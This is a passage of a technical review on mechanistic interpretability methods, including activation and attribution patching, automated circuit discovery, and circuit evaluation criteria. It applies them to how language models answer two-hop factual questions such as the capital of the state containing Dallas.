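Geva and colleagues point out that information may already have moved between positions in a layer before the blocked ones, so they block several layers together. Knockout also removes everything the heads would have copied from "Dallas", so we could not tell from a fall in the probability of "Austin" whether the missing information was "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin".

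Attention can also change the information it carries. Geva and colleagues read the output of each attention layer at the last position as a ranking of tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the model's answer ranked first in at least one layer for 68.2% of the questions, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. At the layers where the answer ranked first, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just passing on the most prominent token. A head that reads from "Dallas" might likewise do one of the two hops itself.

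### Estimating every patch at once

Testing every connection by patching soon takes too many runs of the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges between components. Even at one run per edge, 200 pairs of prompts would take 6.4 million runs. According to *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, not counting the connections between them.

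Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating the results instead. Let $m(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, with the rest of the model computing as usual. For a small change, the metric is close to a straight line:

$$m(a_{\text{donor}}) \approx m(a_{\text{base}}) + (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{base}})$$

The base activation comes from the run being patched. Moving the first term to the other side gives the estimated effect of the patch:

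$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{base}})$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ measures how fast the metric changes as each element of the activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Getting the donor and base activations takes two forward passes, so every patch for a pair of prompts can be estimated in three passes. Nanda calculates that this would be about 30,000 times as fast as patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

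The same idea works for connections. One multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) call this edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the straight line is a poor fit. Suppose an attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is an attention score, and the patch changes $s$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But at $s = 6$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the approximation only for the rest of the model.

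They also found errors where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by a quarter, as −5, makes the total 0, and the component appears irrelevant. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, leaving out that layer's contribution to the gradient, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the combined method AtP\*.

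The estimate fails for some metrics. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is at its minimum of zero when the patched output equals the original output. Its gradient there is also zero, so every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes another solution, EAP-IG, which accumulates gradients along the way from the corrupted input to the clean one.

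Nanda considers the approximation decent for small activations, such as the outputs of individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream. It can also be inaccurate for single edges. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects correlated only weakly with the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be too large.

Nanda and Kramár et al. therefore both recommend using the estimates to decide what to patch. If a component with a high estimate doesn't matter, patching it will reveal the mistake. Missing an important component is worse, because nobody will check it. Kramár et al. suggest patching random groups of the low-scoring components to put an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. In their tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, estimating first and then patching found the most important components with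 less computation than the alternatives they tried.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's activation with the value from a corrupted run. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit. If the divergence increases by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

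The ACDC algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small when tested on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable in other tests. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it tried the edges. On two tiny models built to follow known algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

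Edge attribution patching scores all the edges together and keeps the highest-scoring ones, rather than removing edges in sequence. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand, and edge attribution patching matched those circuits better on two of the tasks. This is surprising because its scores agree so weakly with real patching, but ranking edges is easier than measuring their effects, and the hand-mapped circuits are imperfect too. Syed and colleagues suggest running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved the results on the Python task.

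Newer methods still use patching to evaluate their results. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small, with a reward based on how well the remaining circuit reproduces the model's predictions. After training on twelve behaviours, the policy also found a circuit for one it was not trained on.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. They switched off a component by replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference when every component outside a given set is switched off.

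A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the "John and Mary" circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller version without the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are disabled, had a gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller version would be better, even though it omits relevant heads.

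Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model should have similar results:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

Suppose a model has two parallel paths to the same answer and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is faithful, but if we switch off that path in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the full model still reaches the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that path patching can miss such redundant contributors even when the unexplained effect is zero.

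There are too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But it failed their hardest test, in which they searched for the worst subset one head at a time and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Minimality asks whether every component in the circuit is needed. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a noticeable difference:

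$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| > 0$$

Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value on this test. The test allows $K$ to be removed first because backups may have no effect until the main components are gone. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a stricter procedure that keeps deleting components as long as the circuit remains faithful. If there are two parallel paths, this procedure will delete one of them, so a circuit that is minimal in this sense can fail the completeness test.

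Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher switches components off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which apparently minor changes to this procedure altered the scores substantially. Some evaluations keep every connection between the selected components, including ones the search did not identify, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

*MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits across several models and tasks. It measures how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour and, for models with known circuits, whether each method finds the right edges. Gradient-based estimates and methods that learn which edges to keep performed best. Exact patching became too slow as the models grew.

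A high faithfulness score does not guarantee that the search has found the right mechanism. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit scored at least as well on faithfulness as their full one, but its incompleteness was easier to prove. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model performed much better than the circuit. Faithfulness is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two circuits that both score well.

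Averages can also hide differences between questions like the Dallas one. Suppose a circuit recovers an average of 90% of the logit difference across 100 city prompts. It might recover 90% on each prompt, or all of it on 90 prompts and none on the other ten. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest studying the failures separately, because the model may handle those inputs differently. For example, the model might chain two facts for most cities but link a few well-known ones directly to their state capitals.

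## The path found for two-hop answers in pretrained models

Researchers who study two-hop questions in pretrained models have proposed a specific path. For the Dallas prompt, it has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model works out "Texas" at the position of "Dallas".
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry information about Texas to the last position, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model works out "Austin" at the last position and predicts it.

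Pan and colleagues describe this as an internal chain of thought spread across the model's layers. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. The frontier models of 2026 may work differently. Some experiments only decode an entity from an activation, while others change an activation and measure the effect on the answer.

### Working out "Texas" at the city's position

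In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for this step in three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They assembled 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity ("Dallas" in the Dallas prompt). Their recall score is the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the bridge entity's name.

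They then compared this score with the score for a similar prompt that doesn't refer to the bridge entity. For example, the recall of "Texas" should be higher in the Dallas prompt than in the Oakland prompt. By chance, it would be higher about half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When they changed the relation instead of the entity, the figures were 63% and 76%.

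These results only concern what can be decoded, and they count any increase in the score, however small. The 71% figure also comes from the model's last layer, where the score is the probability that the next word after "Dallas" is "Texas". No later layer can use that state, so a high score there doesn't show that the model retrieved "Texas" in time to work out its capital. When the relation was changed, the smallest model's peak was at layer 20 of 32, which is still not early.

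In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found the bridge entity much earlier with Patchscopes, a decoding method that copies a vector from one prompt into another that leads the model to describe it. The second prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the letter "x". For the Dallas example, one would replace the vector at "x" with the vector at "Dallas" and let the model continue writing. If the model names Texas, the vector encodes Texas in a form the model can put into words.

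Patchscopes involves patching, but it is a decoding method. It changes the run on the description prompt, not the run on the Dallas prompt, so it can't show whether the model uses "Texas" to reach "Austin".

Biran and colleagues built a set of 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models. To filter out some of the shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could answer without the starting entity or without the first relation. In the running example, they would drop the Dallas prompt if the model also completed "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin". They ended up with between 172 and 656 correctly answered questions per model, for which Patchscopes gave these results:

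| Model | Layers | Bridge entity decoded at the subject | Mean layer where it first appears | Answer decoded at the last position | Mean layer where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
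| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the subject's position before the answer appeared at the last position. This is the main evidence for the order of the steps. In LLaMA 3 70B, the gap was less than four of the model's 80 layers.

Biran and colleagues also searched generously. They took the vector from each layer of the model's run on the question, inserted it into every layer of the run on the description prompt, and sampled three continuations each time. For a model with 32 layers, that is about 3,000 continuations per question. A layer counted if one of its continuations mentioned the bridge entity. Even so, they didn't find the bridge entity at the subject's position for 25% to 54% of the questions that the models answered correctly. The method may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer in another way.

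### Carrying the information to the last position

Biran and colleagues tested the second step by intervention, using attention knockout to block attention from the last position to the subject's last token in seven layers at a time. They report that information moved between the two positions for 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. However, these figures count a question if knockout or either of two decoding methods gave a positive result, so they don't show how often blocking attention changed the answer.

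Using Patchscopes alone, Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity at the last position for 34% to 75% of the correctly answered questions. It first appeared there several layers later than it did at the subject, as expected if the model had copied it across. But in three of the six models, it appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. In LLaMA 3 70B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 35.2 on average and the answer at layer 30.7. A model that uses "Texas" at "is" to work out "Austin" should have "Texas" there first. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed in any single case, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether hops line up with layers in this way at all.

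Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the role of attention with a different donor. They used questions that LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B got wrong despite answering both single-hop questions correctly. For the Dallas prompt, their donor would be "The capital of Texas is", which has the same answer but names the bridge entity. They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time, at either the last token of the subject phrase or the last token of the prompt. The probability of the correct answer increased the most when they replaced the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19.

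Information reaches the last position through attention, so this result fits the second step. But the donor run also leads to "Austin", so the inserted attention output may already contain "Austin". The patch would then skip the second hop rather than help the model carry it out.

### Getting from "Texas" to "Austin"

Yang and colleagues tested whether models use the bridge entity by making a very small change to the vector at the subject's position. They moved it in the direction that increases the recall score fastest:

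$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x R(x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector after a given layer, $R$ is the recall score for "Texas" and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. They then checked whether the change made the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt more similar to those for the matching single-hop prompt, "The capital of Texas is". This comparison works even if the model has the wrong capital for Texas.

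The predictions became more similar for 64% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, again at the best layer. The figures for the larger models were 65% and 61%, so the second hop did not improve with size as the first did. A randomly initialised model scored about 50%. Unlike the recall scores, these results come from an intervention, but they show only the direction of the effect, because a prompt counts as a success however little the probability of "Austin" rises.

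In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts when Yang and colleagues changed the entity. Guessing would give 25%, and unrelated tests would give about 45% (0.71 × 0.64, the peak success rates of the two tests). The comparison with 45% is rough because the two peaks come from different layers, but it gives little reason to think that the model was more likely to use the bridge entity on prompts where its recall of that entity improved.

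The results also varied a lot between relations. For 12 of the 52 combinations, both tests succeeded for more than 64% of prompts in the largest model. The abstract reports that the path is used in more than 80% of prompts of these types, but the threshold for both hops together was $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

Li and colleagues made a larger change. They used the logit lens at the last position and found that the bridge entity's score peaked at an earlier layer than the answer's. They then tried to erase the bridge entity from the vector at that position. In the Dallas case, this would mean changing the vector so that the logit lens gives "Texas" the lowest score of any token, while every other token keeps its score. No vector can meet all these conditions exactly, because the vocabulary contains far more tokens than the vector has elements, so they used the closest fit.

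Erasing the bridge entity in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer in both models. Erasing randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect in any layer. This control was needed because the closest fit also disturbs the scores of other tokens, so general damage to the vector could have caused the drop.

Predicting a specific new answer is a stronger test. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this at the last position in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One prompt is "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Replacing the representation of France with one of China should change the answer to "Renminbi", and replacing the representation of "official currency" with one of "capital" should change it to "Paris".

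| Model | Entity replaced | Relation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 85.35% | 56.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.29% | 55.40% |

The table shows how often the model gave the predicted new answer. The entity patches are good evidence that the last position contains information that the later layers use to choose between countries. The relation patches worked only a little over half the time, so the model may combine the relation with other information, or store part of it elsewhere.

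To find which components finally produce the answer, Biran and colleagues decoded layer outputs at the last position and looked for the first layer that ranked the predicted token highest. Among correctly answered questions in LLaMA 2 13B, they found such an MLP layer 68.5% of the time and such an attention layer 28.8% of the time. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figures were only 17.6% and 9.7%, so for many questions no single layer's output ranked the predicted token highest.

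### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues tested the running example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which uses 30 million features instead of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers labelled each feature by reading examples of text that activate it.

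They then drew an attribution graph for the prompt, which shows how strongly the active features influence each other and the answer. After removing the weaker features and connections, they grouped related features by hand. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. The "Texas" and "capital" features together activate features that make the model output "Austin".

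The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of feature groups in the original model. They began by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and those for saying "Austin", but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals instead.
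- Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and for saying "Austin", but had little effect on "Texas".
- Inhibiting the features for saying a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

The model therefore seems to handle the state and the request for a capital separately before combining them. If it had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, we would not expect the "Dallas" intervention to produce another state's capital.

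Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the Oakland prompt to find the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the researchers had changed only the state features. This intervention is more specific than replacing the whole residual stream vector, which would also replace everything else in it.

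The researchers also swapped in features for places other than US states. Some of these features had to be injected more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the path for this prompt. Because the researchers could choose the strength, the swap shows that the later layers can use the state features to select a capital, but not how much the normal answer depends on "Texas" rather than on the shortcut that operates alongside this path.

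The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original MLPs exactly, so the graph includes error nodes to make up the difference. These nodes may affect the answer, but the researchers can't interpret them. The replacement model also copies the original model's attention patterns, so the graph can trace the information that attention heads carry from "Dallas" to "is" but can't explain why the heads attend to "Dallas". This leaves the second step of the proposed path partly unexplained.

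Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer had to match the graph. They consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, because those changes aren't guaranteed to match the graph. They also fixed the labels and groups before running the interventions, so they couldn't choose groups to suit the results.

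The example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. They believe they have captured only a small part of the mechanism even in these cases.

### Failures when the model knows both facts

If the proposed path is right, it should help explain why models fail two-hop questions when they can answer both single-hop questions. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model may work out the bridge entity too late, after the layers that store the second fact.

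Back-patching takes the vector at one position from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and runs the model from there. For example, the vector at "is" after layer 20 could replace the one after layer 8, so that layers 9 to 20 process it again. The inserted vector comes from the same prompt, so the patch can't bring in an answer from a different one.

Biran and colleagues tried this on questions that the models had failed despite knowing both facts:

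| Model | Repaired by back-patching at the subject | Repaired by back-patching at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits. A failure counts as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produces the correct answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 combinations, so some repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct, but this only means that at least one combination preserved each answer. They acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because the user would have to know in advance which layers to choose.

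In LLaMA 2 13B, successful back-patches at the last position mostly moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones. This supports the idea that the lower layers contain knowledge the upper layers lack.

Evidence that the first hop happens late when the model answers incorrectly is weaker. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes first found the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was correct and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The entity also appeared later for wrong answers in three other models, though only by 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, but it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

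Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that the bridge entity can also displace the correct answer. Their questions used a different word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. On 568 such questions about people, LLaMA-2-7B gave the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (here, Mozart's mother Maria) 42.4% of the time. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation, which here would mean naming Mozart's own spouse, Constanze. These three outcomes account for every question, so the researchers probably left out questions that the model got wrong in other ways.

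The first hop of the proposed path can't always happen at the subject, because the subject may come before the first relation in the prompt. In "Dallas's state's capital is", for example, the model can't use both the city and the first relation until "state".

Yu and colleagues used a method they call logit flow to attribute the model's answer to individual neurons without changing any activations. The method scores each neuron by how much that neuron increases the log probability of the answer, and also scores earlier MLP neurons by how strongly they activate important neurons in the attention layers. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge entity, information from the position of the first relation ("mother" in the Mozart example) had a stronger influence than when the model answered correctly.

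Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the late layers at "mother" already favour "Maria", because she would be the answer if the prompt stopped there. When the last position reads from "mother" at around layer 28, it receives a strong signal for "Maria", and only a few layers remain to turn it into "Leopold". They say this partly agrees with Biran and colleagues' account, since the information arrives late, but in their own account the second hop still raises the score for "Leopold", though not enough to overcome "Maria". Activation patching showed a similar pattern across positions.

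To address this, they added a component called back attention, which lets an early layer read the results of later layers at any position. They trained only this component and left the original weights fixed. On a set of two-hop questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 11.5% to 47.8%, with similar gains in three other models. This is consistent with their explanation, but the new component also learned from training examples, so the extra access to later layers may not account for the whole improvement.

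Yao and colleagues found signs of two kinds of failure. Suppose a model fails the Dallas question but correctly answers the same question about Houston, which is also in Texas. The model can then use the capital of Texas in a two-hop question, and they call its failure on Dallas inconsistent. If the model fails for every Texan city they test, they call the case incorrect.

In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the bridge entity could be decoded at the last position in 67.8% of successful cases and 59.8% of inconsistent ones, but in only 17.7% of incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. This suggests that in inconsistent cases the bridge entity usually reaches the last position but the model doesn't use it effectively, whereas in incorrect cases it often doesn't reach this position.

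They tested this by comparing back-patching with a patch that copies a vector from the subject's position to the last position. Back-patching worked better for the inconsistent cases, and copying usually worked better for the incorrect ones. Unlike the decoding results, this is evidence that the two kinds of failure need different repairs, so a single explanation, such as the model working out "Texas" too late, would not cover all of them.

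Li and colleagues' analysis of 200 two-hop examples also points to several causes. The most common error, at 36%, was to stop at the bridge entity, which would mean answering "Texas" to the Dallas question. For another 15%, they applied the logit lens to a typical example, and the bridge entity didn't emerge. In 12%, the model seemed to take a shortcut. For example, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it answered Italy instead of the expected England.

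### Changing the weights along the path

Li and colleagues used the proposed path to decide how to change a model's weights. They edited the output matrix of one of the attention layers they had located. For each failed two-hop question, they changed the matrix so that the layer's output at the last position would match its output for the single-hop question about the bridge entity, while limiting the effect on unrelated inputs.

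A single edit also helped with rewordings of the same question. In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of rewordings for which the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. In OpenAlpaca-3B, it rose from 42.7% to 70.5%. The edit also helped with questions that had the same first hop but a different second hop, which suggests that it did more than teach the model the answer to one question.

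Yao and colleagues started from a different problem. When researchers edit a fact in a model, the model often doesn't use the new fact to answer two-hop questions. The proposed path may explain why. If an edit changes the capital of Texas in the early layers, it may work for "The capital of Texas is" but not for the Dallas prompt, where the model looks up the capital in the later layers.

Yao and colleagues trained the model on short tasks that require it to use the new fact as part of a longer chain, rather than editing particular layers. On one benchmark, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct then answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions about edited facts correctly, compared with 17.6% for ROME, an editing method that changes an early MLP layer. The difference shows that learning a fact in isolation is often not enough to answer multi-hop questions, but it is only weak evidence for the path, because the training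 tasks resembled the test questions. Yao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which where researchers had located a fact didn't predict how well editing there would work.

### How well newer models do

The models in most of these experiments did poorly on two-hop questions. Without the back attention that Yu and colleagues added, the four models they tested answered between 6.5% and 11.5% of one set correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's much higher scores without written steps suggest that larger and newer models do better, although those scores come from a different set of questions. Comparable scores for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find.

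Some newer models do poorly on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on questions where the prompt supplies all the facts. Each prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of one of the other three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Since the models didn't need to recall any facts from their weights, the difficulty must lie in finding the two facts in the prompt or combining them.

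*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between answering single-hop questions and combining the answers, but the studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024. A newer model that answers many more two-hop questions might use the same path more reliably, or it might have learned more shortcuts. The interventions on LLaMA, Pythia and Qwen models can't show which, so researchers would have to repeat them on newer models.

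## Whether the patched state carries the bridge entity

If a researcher replaces an activation in the Dallas run and the probability of "Austin" falls, the activation evidently matters, but it may not represent Texas. It might carry the name of the city or the request for a capital, or the replacement might just have disrupted the later layers.

The interchange intervention is a stronger test because the experimenter can predict which answer should replace "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

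### Swapping a value in the model and in an algorithm

For an interchange intervention, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might follow. For the Dallas question, with $c$ as the city and $s$ as the state, it could be

$$s = \text{state}(c), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{capital}(s)$$

She then picks an activation $h$ that supposedly holds $s$. For a base prompt $b$ and a donor $d$, the same swap should have the same result in the model and in the algorithm:

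$$\text{Model}\big(b;\ h \leftarrow h(d)\big) = \text{Algorithm}\big(b;\ s \leftarrow s(d)\big)$$

On the left, the model processes the Dallas prompt with an activation from the Oakland run. On the right, the algorithm starts from Dallas, but $s$ is set to California. Both sides should give "Sacramento". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the two sides agree. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) states that a score of 100% means the algorithm faithfully describes the model's behaviour under the interventions tested. Such scores are uncommon in practice.

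An algorithm that passes this test for every allowed intervention is a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal definition. A map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and each intervention on the variables must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Researchers usually test only values that real inputs produce, such as California or Ohio.

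A model may not store "Texas" in a separate set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, therefore looks for directions in the space of activations and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the chosen directions, and the rest of the Dallas activation is unchanged. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until the patched model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. Because the search optimises for successful patches, a successful patch is weaker evidence than if the researcher had chosen the directions another way.

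### Ten-hop chains in a looped transformer

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) chose their directions differently in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*. They studied a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers several times. Theirs runs a four-layer block six times. Its training data described 200 invented entities connected by ten relations. Each question names a starting entity and a series of relations, and training rewarded only the final answer.

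Massoli and colleagues trained linear probes to decode the intermediate entities. In ten-hop questions, the probes could typically decode the chain as far as the first entity after one pass, the third after two, the fifth after three and the eighth after four. They then took the directions that the probes used to tell entities apart, which span 199 of the activation's 768 dimensions. At a single position, they replaced the part of the activation along these directions with the corresponding part from a donor question, which started from a different entity but had the same relations still to come.

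The table shows how often the model then gave the donor's final answer:

| Passes completed before the patch | Entity directions replaced | Whole activation replaced | Random directions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

The random control used the same number of directions and changed the activation by the same amount. Massoli and colleagues also patched before the first pass, when the model had not yet worked out any intermediate entity. Random directions gave the donor's answer 51% of the time there, so they left this case out of the comparison.

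The patch probably inserted an intermediate entity rather than the donor's final answer, because the model almost never predicted that answer before the fifth pass, however early the patch. One pass after most of the patches, the probes ranked each of the next two entities in the donor's chain first in 81% to 98% of cases, while the fourth was essentially unaffected. The model apparently continued along the donor's chain from the patched entity.

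Massoli and colleagues also used donor prompts that reached the same bridge entity by a different route. For the Dallas prompt, such a donor could be "The capital of the state that George W. Bush governed is", which also goes through Texas. Inserting its hidden state should leave the answer "Austin" unchanged. In the looped transformer, replacing the entity directions preserved the answer in more than 99.5% of cases. If those directions had held only the starting entity, the answer would usually have changed.

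All these results come from one set of trained weights, since the three repetitions varied only the questions and donors. The patches also covered only the questions, between 51% and 97% of them, for which the probes could decode the chain up to the most common stopping point and no further. A small model trained on invented facts may also not represent entities as a large language model does. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports a related effect in pretrained models that process images and text, where changing the part of an activation associated with a concept could redirect answers to multi-step questions.

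### Patches along dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can produce the predicted answer through a direction the model does not normally use.

To adapt their example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Dallas and −1 for Oakland, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for both cities, so the Dallas activation is $(1, 0)$ and the Oakland activation is $(-1, 0)$. Later layers do use the second coordinate, and a negative value there would make the model answer "Sacramento".

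Replacing the first coordinate has no effect, because nothing reads it. Replacing the second has no effect either, because it is the same in both runs. But consider a patch along the diagonal direction $v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1)$. The Oakland activation has a component of $-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}$ along $v$, and the Dallas activation has $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

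The second coordinate is now −1, a value it had in neither original run, and the model answers "Sacramento". The patch changed the second coordinate because the cities differ in the first. Neither coordinate contributed to the model's normal answer, but the patch makes the diagonal appear to represent the state. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected, the second dormant and the result an interpretability illusion.

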